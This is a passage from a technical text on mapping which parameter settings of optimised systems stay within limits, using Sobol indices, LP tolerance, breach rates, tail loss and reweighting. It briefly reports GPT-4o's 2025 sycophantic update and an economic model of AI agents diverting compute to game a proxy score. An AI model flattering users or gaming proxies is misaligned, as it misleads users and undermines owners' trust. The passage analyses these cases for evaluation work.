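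The other reason is that effects can add up even when inputs don't interact. In the sum x₁ + x₂, a change in one input has the same effect whatever the other's value. Suppose each input ranges from −1 to 1 and the sum must not exceed 1. Starting from zero, either input can rise to 1 alone, but raising both to 1 gives a sum of 2. If both rise by the same amount, each can reach only 0.5. An eighth of all combinations exceed the limit. With ten inputs rising equally, each can reach only 0.1, and about 29% of all combinations exceed the limit.

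Both reasons apply to the robot. At the fast corner, each change alone raises the speed from 1 to 1.5, so adding the two effects gives a speed of 2, which is already too fast. The interaction raises it further, to 2.25. At the slow corner, adding the two effects gives a speed of 0, and the interaction raises it to 0.25, which is still too slow.

The size of an interaction also depends on the scale of measurement. The logarithm of the robot's speed is log a − log b, which has no interaction, but taking logarithms does not make any failing setting acceptable. Without an interaction, an analyst can predict the joint outcome by adding the separate effects, but still has to compare that sum with the limit.

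### Sobol indices

Sobol indices, which take their name from the mathematician Ilya Sobol, divide the variance of an outcome among the parameters and their interactions. The analyst gives each parameter a range and a probability distribution and assumes that the parameters vary independently. If Y is the outcome, the first-order index of parameter Xᵢ is

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y).

Here E[Y | Xᵢ] is the average outcome at one value of Xᵢ, with all the other parameters varying. If that average changes a lot as Xᵢ changes, the index is high. The total index is

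Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | X₋ᵢ)] / Var(Y),

where X₋ᵢ stands for all the parameters except Xᵢ. It is the share of the variance that remains, on average, when we fix everything but Xᵢ, so it includes every interaction in which Xᵢ takes part. The difference Tᵢ − Sᵢ is the share due to those interactions. For the product x₁x₂, with both inputs uniform on −1 to 1, each first-order index is 0 and each total index is 1, so interaction carries all the variance. For the sum, both indices of each input are 1/2.

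Analysts usually estimate the indices by random sampling:

1. Draw N settings at random and store them as the rows of a table A. Draw another N and store them in a table B.
2. For each parameter i, copy A and replace its column i with column i of B. Call the result Cᵢ.
3. Run the system at every setting in A, B and all the Cᵢ.
4. Average over matching rows to get

Sᵢ ≈ mean of f(B)·[f(Cᵢ) − f(A)] / Var(Y),

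Tᵢ ≈ mean of ½·[f(A) − f(Cᵢ)]² / Var(Y).

The first formula works because B and Cᵢ share only parameter i, so any correlation between their outcomes must come from that parameter. The second works because A and Cᵢ differ only in parameter i, so any difference between their outcomes involves it. In a system that learns, the outcomes may also differ because training starts from a random state, which inflates the total index unless the analyst corrects for it.

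With k parameters, the procedure takes N(k + 2) runs, and N is often in the hundreds or thousands. Three reward weights with N = 1,000 would need 5,000 training runs, which would take a single workstation almost seven years even at the simulated arm's minimum of 12 hours each. The Morris method needs far fewer runs, but it gives only a rough measure of how much the effects vary.

For the robot, we can calculate the indices exactly. If a and b are uniform over their intervals in the box, the weight a alone accounts for 42% of the variance in speed, b alone for 53%, and their interaction for only 4%, after rounding. A quarter of the box still fails, so a small interaction index does not show that the intervals are safe to combine.

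We cannot locate the boundary from these shares, because the limits do not appear in the formulas. If we widened the acceptable speeds to run from 0.25 to 2.25, the whole box would pass, but the indices would stay the same. Choosing a different range for a would change the indices but not the acceptable region.

One way to bring the limits in is to let Y be 1 if a setting passes and 0 if it fails.

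| Outcome | Share due to a alone | Share due to b alone | Share due to interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 42% | 53% | 4% |
| Pass or fail | 22% | 11% | 67% |

The weight b accounts for more of the variation in speed, but a accounts for more of the variation in whether the robot passes. The second row is more useful for choosing which parameters to map, but it does not identify which settings pass. A high interaction share on this measure also does not prove that the intervals fail to combine. Pass or fail would show interaction even if the acceptable region were a box, because a setting would pass only when both parameters were in range.

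### Ranging and tolerance in linear programming

Analysts have long known how to handle parameters that change together in linear programming, which maximises or minimises a weighted sum subject to straight-line constraints. For example, a workshop might earn 20 dollars per stool and 30 per table, with four hours and six planks available. Each item takes an hour, and a stool uses one plank and a table three. The best plan is three stools and one table, which earns 90 dollars. Four stools would earn 80 dollars, and two tables 60.

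Ranging means changing one coefficient until a different plan becomes best. The stool price can vary from 10 to 30 dollars with the table price at 30, and the table price can vary from 20 to 60 dollars with the stool price at 20. As percentages of the nominal prices, these intervals match the robot's, because in both cases only a ratio matters.

Xu and Burer (2015), in *Robust Sensitivity Analysis of the Optimal Value of Linear Programming*, describe two older ways of handling simultaneous changes. One is the 100-percent rule, which expresses each change as a fraction of the largest change that ranging allows in that direction. If the fractions add up to no more than 1, the best plan stays best. Raising the stool price by 10% uses a fifth of its allowance, and cutting the table price by 20% uses three fifths, so the plan stays best when both prices change together. The rule is inconclusive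 when the fractions add up to more than 1. If the workshop raises both prices by 45%, the fractions add up to 1.35, but the plan stays best because the ratio of the prices has not changed.

The rule relies on the acceptable region being convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The prices at which a given plan is best always form a convex region, and the robot's wedge is also convex. A convex region that contains the ends of each interval also contains the diamond that joins them, but it may not contain the whole box that the intervals span. The diamond fills half the box with two parameters and 1/k! of it with k parameters, which is less than a three-millionth for ten parameters.

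The other method is the tolerance approach, which Xu and Burer trace to the operations researcher Richard Wendell. It finds the largest percentage by which all the coefficients may vary at once, each independently of the others. We can derive it by comparing the best plan with one rival. Let cᵢ be the nominal price of item i, and let Dᵢ be how many more of that item the best plan makes than the rival. The best plan leads by Σ cᵢDᵢ. If every price is off by a fraction t in the least favourable direction, the lead shrinks by t·Σ |cᵢDᵢ|. The best plan therefore still wins as long as

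t ≤ Σ cᵢDᵢ / Σ |cᵢDᵢ|.

The tolerance is the smallest such ratio over all rival plans. Compared with four stools, the best plan earns 30 dollars more from the table and 20 less from having one fewer stool, so the ratio is 10/50, or 20%. Compared with two tables, the ratio is 30/90, or a third. The tolerance is therefore 20%. If the table's price falls by 20% and the stool's rises by 20%, both sell for 24 dollars and the best plan ties with four stools.

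The same calculation works for the reward weights of a Markov decision process, because a policy's expected total reward is a weighted sum in which each weight multiplies the expected amount of whatever it rewards. A policy is optimal if no change of action in a single state would improve it, so it doesn't have to be compared with every rival. With 100 states and four actions in each, 300 linear inequalities define its tile, and the tolerance is the smallest ratio among them. Transition probabilities don't fit this formula, because the expected total depends on them in a more complicated way.

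The workshop and the robot both have a tolerance of 20%, but the workshop keeps the same plan within its tolerance, whereas the robot changes speed with almost every change in the weights while staying within the limits. The tolerance for staying optimal can therefore be much smaller than the tolerance for staying acceptable.

Xu and Burer study how the best attainable value changes when prices and requirements vary together. In one of their examples, a buyer needs two units from two suppliers who each charge 1, so the cost is 2. The requirement may vary from 1 to 3 units and the first supplier's price from 0.5 to 1.5. Changing only the requirement gives costs from 1 to 3, and changing only the price gives costs from 1 to 2. Changing both gives costs from 0.5 to 3, so changing one at a time reveals the highest cost but not the lowest.

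In the problem studied, when the parameters vary within a box, the extreme values occur at its corners, as long as those values are finite. But twenty parameters give over a million corners, and the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large case. For a proxy, the extreme values would be scores, so designers would still need separate measures of acceptability.

### Reward weights that conflict and weights that agree

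For most learned systems, the only way to find interactions between parameters is to test combinations. Jia and How (2026), in *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences*, did this with a simulated robot arm that has to move a rod past six fixed cylinders in three rows. An operator asks for a particular gap in each row. The arm's trained network proposes paths, and a program adjusts each proposed path to lower a weighted sum of two penalties. One penalty rises with distance from the requested gaps, and the other with closeness to the cylinders. The program searches again at each setting, so the policy in use is re-optimised even though the network stays frozen.

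With no weight on the cylinder cost, the arm reached the goal without a collision in 35% of episodes. It did so in every episode with a weight of 1, and in 90% of episodes with weights of 10, 100 and 1,000. But at the large weights the arm stopped following the operator's route, and its success rate was roughly that of the frozen network, which avoids the cylinders 92.7% of the time when it can choose any route. Jia and How noticed this because they also recorded how often the arm went through the requested gap. Only weights near 1 worked well by both measures, whereas every weight from 1 to 1,000 would look acceptable if the only requirement were a 90% success rate.

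They then varied the weight together with the step size, which sets how far each adjustment moves the path. The table gives the average success rate over three repeats.

| Weight on the cylinder cost | Step size 8 | Step size 16 | Step size 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.6% | 93.3% | 73.3% |
| 1 | 100% | 93.3% | 55.6% |
| 10 | 89.4% | 77.2% | 52.8% |

The best weight is 1 at the smallest step size and 0.1 at the largest, so the two parameters interact. From a weight of 0.1 and a step size of 8, raising only the weight to 10 lowers success by about 6 percentage points, and raising only the step size to 32 lowers it by about 22. Adding these losses predicts 67% success when both are raised, but the measured rate is 53%, and the 14-point gap is much larger than the variation between repeats. If the minimum acceptable rate were 60% (a threshold not taken from Jia and How), each change alone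 would pass and so would the predicted rate for both together, but the measured rate would be too low.

Their smaller experiment produced a sharper boundary. A simulated path had to avoid walls and, where possible, a lawn, with a separate weight for each. Only five of the 20 pairs of weights kept every path out of the walls. With a wall weight of 30 and a lawn weight of 3, the paths stayed out of the walls, but raising the lawn weight to 10 sent the path into a wall in 189 of 200 episodes. An interval for the wall weight is therefore meaningful only for a stated lawn weight.

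Jia and How address this by changing the form of the proxy. Their program replaces the fixed weight with a multiplier that it recalculates at every adjustment, just large enough to make the cylinder cost fall at a chosen rate. Raising that rate beyond what the path needs has little effect, because the multiplier doesn't overshoot. In the first experiment, every rate constant they tried from 0.1 to 1,000 gave 100% success. This widened the acceptable interval far more than tuning the fixed weight could have. Step size still had an effect, with success falling to 75% at the largest step.

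Other weights hardly interact. In *AirNav*, Cai, Rao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to fly a drone through a city by following written directions. Two terms of its reward concern the next point on the route. One rewards getting closer to it, and the other rewards facing the right way. Cai and colleagues tried all nine combinations of 0.5, 1 and 2 for the two weights and kept the rest of the reward fixed. The success rate on unfamiliar test routes stayed between 50.4% and 51.8%. For the four combinations of 0.5 and 2, adding the separate effects of the two weights predicts the success rate to within 0.3 percentage points.

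The terms themselves do matter, since success fell to 46% when Cai and colleagues removed both. The flat grid shows only that changing how much each term counts makes little difference over a fourfold range. All nine training runs began from the same model, which already succeeded 40% of the time, and this may have kept the results close together. Whether the whole grid is acceptable depends on the limit. All nine settings pass at 50%, but four fall short at 51%, by margins that could easily be noise.

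The results for the drone and the arm probably differ because of how the terms relate. A drone flying towards the next point usually has to face roughly the right way, so the same behaviour mostly increases both rewards. In the arm's task, moving sideways to reach the requested gap also brings the rod closer to a cylinder, so the two costs conflict directly. When runs are scarce, it makes sense to use them first on pairs of weights whose terms conflict.

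A grid can also be hard to interpret because of how its author scored it. Orme, Yu and Tan (2026), in *SafeCtrl-RL*, describe a program that revises a chatbot's instructions until its reply is both safe and useful. The program learns from the reward

r = q^(αβ) · s^((1−α)β),

where q is the quality of the reply and s its safety, both between 0 and 1. The parameter α shifts importance from safety to quality, and β makes the reward stricter. Orme and colleagues tested a five-by-five grid, and the best α changed with β: it was 0.6 at β = 1, 0.8 at β = 2, and 0.2 at β = 5.

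This apparent interaction may come from how performance is scored. Orme and colleagues define their performance score as the reward itself, so α and β can change the score without changing any reply. With β = 5, a reply with quality 0.9 and safety 0.6 scores 0.12 if α is 0.2 and 0.39 if α is 0.8. Mapping the acceptable settings would require reporting quality and safety separately.

### Combining ranges and combining changes

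Experts often give a separate range for each uncertain number, and an analyst then has to decide which combinations to consider. Pinter (2026) gives an example from economics in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*. In his model, firms give computing capacity to AI agents, which may divert some of it to raise a proxy score that the owners don't value. Diversion raises the chance of a loss that hits all firms. That risk makes honest work less rewarding, which encourages more diversion.

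Pinter asked four families of language models, three times each, for plausible parameter values. The central values in each of the 12 responses led to a single equilibrium, with 1% to 7% of capacity diverted. So did each of the 36 scenarios the language models supplied. He then combined values from within the ranges that one response gave for each parameter, and this combination has three equilibria, with diversion of about 0, 8.5% and 28.1%. The middle one is unstable, so the economy would tend towards one of the other two. By the economic model's formula, the chance of the common loss is zero at the lowest equilibrium and about 63% at the highest.

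A one-at-a-time analysis would have missed this. Let p be the probability of the common loss when agents divert a tenth of capacity, and ρ the share of income that survives it. Pinter shows that there is only one equilibrium if

λ(1 − ρ) / 1.8 < 1, where λ = −10·ln(1 − p).

In that response's central assessment, p is 0.5% and ρ is 85%, which puts the left side at about 0.004. Pinter's combination sets both p and ρ at 30%. Raising p alone gives 0.30, and lowering ρ alone gives 0.02, so either change leaves a single equilibrium. Making both changes gives 1.39, and a single equilibrium is no longer guaranteed. The third parameter, the agents' weight on the proxy score, doesn't appear in this condition, so changing it alone would not have revealed the problem.

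No language model proposed Pinter's combination, and he gives no probability for it. The example shows what can happen in the model, but gives little indication of how likely it is in a real economy. It also complicates feasibility mapping, because the same parameter setting can lead to an acceptable or an unacceptable outcome depending on where the system starts, and a single run would record only one of them.

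Developers face a similar problem when they test changes separately and then release them together. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and it became noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after completing the rollout. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company's engineers often test many small adjustments independently and then combine them into one model. This update included changes to the use of feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but together they may have made the model more sycophantic.

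One of the changes was a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. In what it calls an early assessment, OpenAI says it believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It did not publish the weights or any results for the separate changes, so outsiders cannot check this explanation or tell whether the changes interacted or just added up.

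The added weights could cause such a failure just by accumulating. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal has a weight of 1, three new signals each have a weight of 0.2, and sycophancy stays acceptably low as long as the primary signal has at least two thirds of the total weight. The primary signal's share is 83% with one new signal, 71% with two, and 63% with all three. Each new signal would pass a test on its own, and so would each pair, but all three together would bring the share below the threshold.

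OpenAI evaluated the combined model before releasing it. The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy and released the model because of the users' response.

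## What to record at each setting: breaches and tail losses

Tests such as OpenAI's count only the failures that someone has defined. Once the limits are defined, a feasibility map needs to record, at every setting, how often runs cross a limit and how bad the worst runs are, since an average shows neither.

Suppose now that slopes and sensor faults sometimes make the delivery robot go faster than the speed it chose. The proxy score still depends only on the chosen speed, so the robot still chooses v* = a/b. Its actual speed is v* in 97% of runs, 1.6 times v* in 2%, and 3 times v* in 1%. The loss in a run is the amount by which the actual speed exceeds 1.5, or zero if it doesn't. At the nominal setting, the possible speeds are 1, 1.6 and 3, so the losses are 0, 0.1 and 1.5, and 3% of runs contain a breach.

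### The record of a breach

A good record lets someone else reproduce the run and judge how serious it was. For one of the robot's worst runs, it might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Parameter setting | a = 1, b = 1, policy optimised at this setting |
| Random seed | 4071 |
| Limit crossed | Speed no higher than 1.5 |
| Size | Peak speed of 3, an excess of 1.5 |
| Duration | 6 seconds of a 90-second delivery |
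| Proxy score | 0.5, the usual value at this setting |

The seed is the number that starts the random number generator, and the same seed at the same setting should reproduce the run. The record for a system that learns needs two seeds, one for training and one for the test episode. If one training run in ten produces a reckless policy, the overall breach rate may be the same as if every policy were reckless in one episode in ten, but testers can find the reckless policy and discard it.

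The size and duration of a breach are separate entries because a robot that exceeds the limit by 0.1 for a whole corridor may need a different repair from one that exceeds it by 1.5 for a second. Several crossings in the same run count as one breach.

The last entry shows whether someone watching the proxy would have noticed the breach. The robot scores 0.5 whether it moves at 1 or at 3, so its score gives no warning. The entry also gives some indication of how more optimisation will affect breaches. Lee and Kong's car loses 50 points when it crashes, so a stronger search for points should lead to fewer avoidable crashes. If the score stays normal during a breach, a stronger search won't tend to remove the breach, and if the score rises, a stronger search may produce more breaches of the same kind.

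The log should also include runs with no breach, along with the highest speed reached in each. Without these runs, nobody can calculate the breach rate or see how many runs came close to the limit.

Reusing the same seeds at every setting makes the settings easier to compare. *Quantile Propagation Planning for Budgeted Tail-Risk Evaluation* (Han, Huang et al., 2026), a study of planning with few simulations, does this when comparing planning methods, so that each method faces the same random disturbances. For the robot, shared seeds mean that the same runs go wrong at v* = 1 and v* = 1.2, and the measured breach rates are identical, as they should be. With separate seeds and 100 runs each, the difference between the two rates would have a standard error of 2.4 percentage points. The disadvantage of shared seeds is that an unrepresentative set affects every setting. If the threefold speed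 never occurs in the chosen seeds, for example, it is missing from the whole map.

The log should also mark runs in which testers deliberately searched for failures. Duffey (2026), in *Admissibility Alignment*, proposes to judge AI systems by the distribution of outcomes their policies produce. He encourages testers to search for scenarios that cause failures, but separates this from estimating how likely failures are. Twenty breaches in a hundred hand-picked scenarios are useful for repairs, but they don't imply a breach rate of 20%.

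### Fixing the limits before the sweep

An analyst who sees the results before choosing the limit can usually find one that gives the desired answer. Suppose the designers accept a breach rate of up to 2%, and the nominal setting fails with 3%. If someone then raises the speed limit from 1.5 to 1.6, the runs at exactly 1.6 no longer count as breaches. The breach rate drops to 1% and the setting passes, even though the robot behaves just as it did before.

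The choice of what to measure matters as much as the limit. In one of Han and colleagues' tests, a planner controls a battery for 24 hours at each of four sites, with simulated demand based on real electricity records. Before the test, they chose to record whether the battery ever held too little charge to keep the site's imports from the grid within capacity. Their method reduced the share of runs with such a shortfall by 36 to 52.5 percentage points, compared with a planner that ignores random disturbances. After freezing the protocol, they added a second measure, whether imports went over capacity, which they label exploratory. By that measure, the reduction was only 14.5 to 29 points. Both results favour their method, but someone who chose the measure after seeing the results could have made the benefit look about twice as large by reporting the first instead of the second.

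They also required their method to lower the tail cost by at least 10%, with 95% confidence at each site. Three of the four sites passed. When they raised the confidence level to 98.75% per site, to allow for testing four sites at once, only two passed. A map may have hundreds of settings, and some unacceptable ones will pass by luck, so the analyst should choose the correction for multiple tests in advance as well.

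Designers sometimes have a good reason to change a limit later, for example if they learn that a speed of 1.4 already frightens people. They can then recalculate every result from the stored peak speeds. They should keep the old limit and the date of the change in the record.

### From a count to a breach rate

The obvious estimate of a breach rate is p̂ = k/n, where k is the number of runs with a breach and n the number of runs. A common 95% interval adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). This works badly for rare events. Three breaches in 100 runs give 3% plus or minus 3.3 points, which includes negative rates. The Wilson interval avoids this problem:

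[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z·√( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

If three of 100 runs breach, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for the breach rate extends from 1.0% to 8.5%. If the limit on the breach rate is 2%, 100 runs are too few to tell whether the setting is acceptable.

Duffey recommends the bootstrap as the default and the Wilson interval, or a similar exact one, when runs are few. To use the bootstrap, the analyst draws n runs at random from the original n, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the estimate. Doing this many times shows how much the estimate varies. The bootstrap fails when there are no breaches, because every redrawn sample also has none and the interval shrinks to zero width.

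Clean runs do give an upper bound. If the true breach rate is p, the chance that n independent runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. After 100 clean runs, the breach rate could still be as high as about 3%. To show that the rate is at most 1%, we need 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which takes 299 clean runs. Showing that it is at most 0.1% takes 2,995.

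A plan that allows one breach needs 473 runs to support the same 1% claim. The analyst has to choose between the two plans before starting the runs. Suppose someone does 299 runs, sees one breach, and then continues to 473 in the hope of seeing no more. If the true breach rate is 1%, this procedure passes the setting 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

The bound also depends on what counts as a run. The ten thousand time steps in one delivery are not independent trials, because a robot that is too fast at one moment is probably still too fast at the next. And 299 clean episodes with one trained policy support a claim only about that policy, not about others trained at the same setting.

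### The Basel count of exceptions

Bank regulators have used a rule based on counting breaches since the 1990s. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for them, lets some banks use their own risk models to calculate the capital they must hold against trading losses, provided that the models pass a test against real results. Each day the model gives a value at risk, a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days. A day with a larger loss is an exception. Over 250 trading days, about a year, an accurate model should average 2.5 exceptions.

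The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, in force since January 2023, sorts the results into a green zone (up to four exceptions), an amber zone (five to nine) and a red zone (ten or more). The capital multiplier is 1.50 in the green zone, rises with each exception from 1.70 to 1.92 in the amber zone, and is 2.00 in the red zone, where the supervisor may also forbid the model. The Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the probabilities behind these zones, from which we can calculate how often a model ends up in each.

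| True rate of exceptions | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (accurate model) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A single cut-off at five exceptions would reject about one accurate model in nine and still accept 44% of models with twice the permitted rate. Raising the cut-off would reject fewer accurate models but accept more inaccurate ones, and lowering it would do the reverse. The Basel Committee therefore created a middle zone, in which the supervisor asks for more information. A feasibility map involves the same trade-off, so it also needs an undecided category.

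The Basel rule is lenient by the standard of the previous section. Four exceptions in 250 days put a bank in the green zone, although the 95% upper bound on its true exception rate is more than 3%. Even a year without exceptions doesn't quite show that the rate is below 1%, because at a true rate of exactly 1% such a year occurs 8.1% of the time. The rule accepts a model until there is evidence against it, which is reasonable when the bank has to hold capital anyway and the count only adjusts the amount. For a limit that protects people, the designers should ask for evidence that the setting is safe, so the test of 299 clean runs is the better one to follow.

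Banks must count a day as an exception if its result or risk figure is missing, and they must document and explain every exception. Anyone building a map should treat crashed simulations the same way. Saltelli and colleagues observed that models crash more often when several inputs change at once, so discarding the crashed runs would make the corners of the parameter space look safer than they are.

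The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), which introduced the three zones, describes simplicity as the main attraction of counting. The main assumption is that exceptions on different days are independent, which can fail in a crisis, when bad days come together. Counting also ignores the size of losses. A bank with four exceptions is in the green zone whether its loss on each of those days was 1% above its value at risk or ten times its value at risk.

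### Value at risk and tail loss

Let L be the loss in a run and α the share of runs that we regard as the tail, such as 5%. The value at risk is the smallest loss that no more than a share α of runs exceed:

VaR_α = min { ℓ : P(L > ℓ) ≤ α }.

It marks where the tail begins. The tail loss, or CVaR, is the average loss over the whole tail. Han and colleagues use a standard formula for it:

CVaR_α = min over v of { v + E[max(L − v, 0)] / α }.

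The minimum occurs when v equals the value at risk. The formula then gives the value at risk plus the average amount by which tail losses exceed it.

Take the robot at v* = 1. Only 3% of runs have any loss, so the value at risk for the worst 5% is zero. The worst 5% of runs consist of the 1% with a loss of 1.5, the 2% with a loss of 0.1, and another 2% with no loss. The tail loss is therefore

(0.01 × 1.5 + 0.02 × 0.1) / 0.05 = 0.34.

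At v* = 1.2, the two faster speeds are 1.92 and 3.6, the losses are 0.42 and 2.1, and the tail loss is 0.588.

| Chosen speed v* | Breach rate | Average loss | Worst-5% tail loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1% | 0.012 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 3% | 0.017 | 0.34 |
| 1.2 | 3% | 0.029 | 0.588 |
| 1.5 | 3% | 0.048 | 0.96 |

The breach rate jumps from 1% to 3% once v* passes 0.9375, where 1.6 times v* reaches the limit, and then stays at 3% up to 1.5. Within that range, a limit on the breach rate either accepts every speed or rejects every speed. The tail loss keeps rising:

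[ 0.01(3v* − 1.5) + 0.02(1.6v* − 1.5) ] / 0.05 = 1.24v* − 0.9.

If the designers accept a tail loss of at most 0.4, v* cannot exceed 1.3/1.24, or 1.048. The upper limit on a/b falls from 1.5 to 1.048, and the simultaneous tolerance of the two weights falls from 20% to about 2.4%. The nominal setting still passes but is now close to the boundary.

To estimate the tail loss from n runs:

1. Calculate the loss in every run and sort the runs from worst to best.
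2. Add up the losses of the worst αn runs. If αn is not a whole number, count the last run in part. With 250 runs and α = 5%, for example, add the worst twelve and half of the thirteenth.
3. Divide by αn.
4. Use the bootstrap to get an interval.

Counting only part of a run, or only some of a group of tied runs, can change the result a great deal. Duffey's printed formula averages every run whose loss is at least the value at risk. For the robot at v* = 1, the value at risk is zero, so the formula averages all the runs and gives 0.017 instead of 0.34. Han and colleagues' procedure includes only the fraction of the tied runs needed to fill the tail.

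### How few runs inform the tail

The tail loss averages only the worst outcomes, so most runs affect it only by adding to the total number of runs. Han and colleagues measure the worst 10%, so each tail figure in their main tests, which used 200 repeats per method, is an average of 20 outcomes. In a later check they used 1,000 repeats, which give 100 tail outcomes. Getting 100 outcomes in the worst 5% would take 2,000 runs at every setting, and getting 100 in the worst 1% would take 10,000.

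One simulation shows how uncertain an estimate of tail cost can be. A controller earns more by opening a throttle further, but risks an overload. Planning that accounted for tail losses reduced overloads from five in 200 runs to one. The estimated tail cost fell by 4.8, but the one-sided 95% lower bound on that reduction was only 0.8. The average cost rose by about 2, so a designer who compared only averages would have chosen the planner with more overloads.

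The robot's threefold speed has a 1% chance of occurring in each run, so a sample of 100 runs misses it 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.366). The worst-5% estimate then averages five runs with no severe losses. At v* = 1.2, the true tail loss is 0.588, well over the limit of 0.4, but the setting still passes about 35% of the time. At v* = 1, the true tail loss of 0.34 is acceptable, but the setting fails if the sample contains two or more severe runs, which happens 26% of the time. Bootstrapping doesn't help when the severe event is missing, because it only redraws runs already in the sample.

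### Two policies with the same average

Duffey gives a small example of two policies that differ in a way their averages don't show. A run has 20 steps and starts under normal conditions. At each step, conditions have a 2% chance of turning adverse, and then they stay adverse. An aggressive policy earns 1.2 per normal step and a cautious one earns 1.0. Both lose 2 per adverse step, and the aggressive policy also loses 10 when conditions turn. A run is a breach if its total is −40 or lower. Duffey simulated each policy 200,000 times.

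| | Aggressive policy | Cautious policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average utility | 8.75 | 8.87 |
| Breach rate | 7.8% | 2.0% |
| Worst-5% tail loss | 47.4 | 37.6 |

The averages are almost equal, but the aggressive policy breaches the limit nearly four times as often. If the maximum acceptable breach rate is set anywhere between 2.1% and 7.6%, the cautious policy passes and the aggressive one fails.

We can check the breach rates by hand. The cautious policy reaches −40 only if all 20 steps are adverse. This requires conditions to turn at the first step, which has a probability of 2%. The aggressive policy reaches −40 if at least 17 steps are adverse. This requires conditions to turn within the first four steps, which has a probability of 1 − 0.98⁴, or 7.8%.

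The check also shows that a breach rate can depend heavily on whether a total exactly at the limit counts as a breach. The cautious policy's worst possible total is exactly −40. If the rule said "lower than −40" instead of "−40 or lower", the policy's breach rate would be zero, but its tail loss would still be 37.6. Recording both figures protects against reading too much into the breach rate when the limit falls on a common outcome.

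This is a constructed example in which a single author chose the rewards and gave the aggressive policy its extra penalty. It shows that two policies can have nearly the same average and very different tails, but not how often this happens in deployed systems.

### When the assumed distribution is wrong

The 95% interval for the aggressive policy's breach rate is narrow, from 7.7% to 7.9%, because it covers only the randomness of the simulation and takes the 2% chance of adverse conditions as given. If the true chance were 4%, the breach rates would be about 15% and 4%. Duffey acknowledges that every result depends on the assumed scenarios, and suggests reading results from a poorly calibrated simulator as bounds under stated assumptions. But those results are upper bounds on the real risk only if the simulator overstates it.

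The robot's acceptable region is just as sensitive. If the threefold speed occurs in 2% of runs instead of 1%, the tail loss at v* = 1 rises from 0.34 to 0.64, and the highest acceptable speed falls from 1.048 to 0.833. An error of one percentage point in this frequency, which may be a guess, therefore makes the nominal setting unacceptable.

This objection applies to breach rates and averages as well as to tail losses. Designers can avoid assuming any probabilities by requiring that the worst case be acceptable. For the robot, this means 3v* ≤ 1.5, so v* can be at most 0.5. Since 0.5 is also the minimum useful speed, only one speed is left, and the simultaneous tolerance is zero. Designers will probably have to make some assumption about how often things go wrong if they want the robot to deliver parcels.

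They can at least find out how much the assumption matters. *Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis* (Lemaître, Sergienko and colleagues, 2018) estimates how a failure probability would change if an input had a different distribution, without running the model again. Let f be the distribution that produced the runs and f′ the altered one. Each failed run gets the weight f′(x)/f(x), where x is the input's value in that run, and the new failure probability is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of runs. If the threefold speed is twice as likely under f′, each failed run that contains it counts twice. In 1,000 robot runs with 20 moderate and 10 severe breaches, the estimated breach rate becomes (20 + 2 × 10)/1,000, or 4%.

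Lemaître and colleagues choose f′ by specifying a new mean or variance for the input and taking the distribution with that mean or variance that is closest to the original. To change the mean, they multiply f(x) by exp(λx) and rescale the result so that the probabilities add up to 1, choosing λ to give the required mean. Extreme values gain the most weight. Raising the robot's average speed multiplier by about 2% in this way, from 1.032 to 1.054, nearly doubles the chance of the threefold speed.

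They applied the method to a model of a river that may overflow a dyke. The river overflowed in about 86 of 100,000 simulations. They reused these simulations to estimate the effect of shifting the mean of each uncertain input by up to one standard deviation. A higher average flow greatly increased the chance of a flood, and a smoother riverbed reduced it by a similar factor. The height of the riverbed at either end of the stretch hardly mattered. An engineer would therefore do better to spend money measuring the flow and the roughness of the bed than surveying its height.

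Reweighting existing runs works when the environment's conditions change but the policy stays fixed. It cannot replace optimising again when the proxy's weights change, because the old runs then come from the wrong policy. It also cannot account for values outside the range of the original distribution, since no run contains them.

### Events that no run contains

Importance sampling makes rare events common in the simulation, then corrects for this by weighting the runs. The analyst draws scenarios from a distribution Q in which hazards are more common, and weights each run by P/Q, where P is its probability under the distribution of interest. For the robot, we could draw the three speed multipliers equally often. The weights are then 2.91 for a normal run, 0.06 for the 1.6-fold speed and 0.03 for the threefold speed. A hundred runs would include about 33 at the threefold speed, with a negligible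 chance of including none. At v* = 1, the standard error of the breach rate falls from 1.7 percentage points to 0.24, and that of the tail loss from about 0.30 to 0.04.

The improvement is large because we already knew which event was dangerous and how often it occurs. If the 1% is wrong, the weight of 0.03 is also wrong, and the estimate will be precise but inaccurate. When the weights are unknown, Duffey suggests treating the unweighted results as conservative upper bounds. This is sound if the oversampled scenarios are the more dangerous ones, which the analyst may not know.

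Importance sampling adds runs only for events that someone has thought of. Suppose the robot reaches five times its chosen speed in one run in 1,000. At v* = 1, the loss in that run is 3.5, which adds 0.07 to the tail loss and brings it to 0.41, just over the limit. A thousand ordinary runs would have a 37% chance of missing this event, and importance sampling over the three known multipliers would always miss it.

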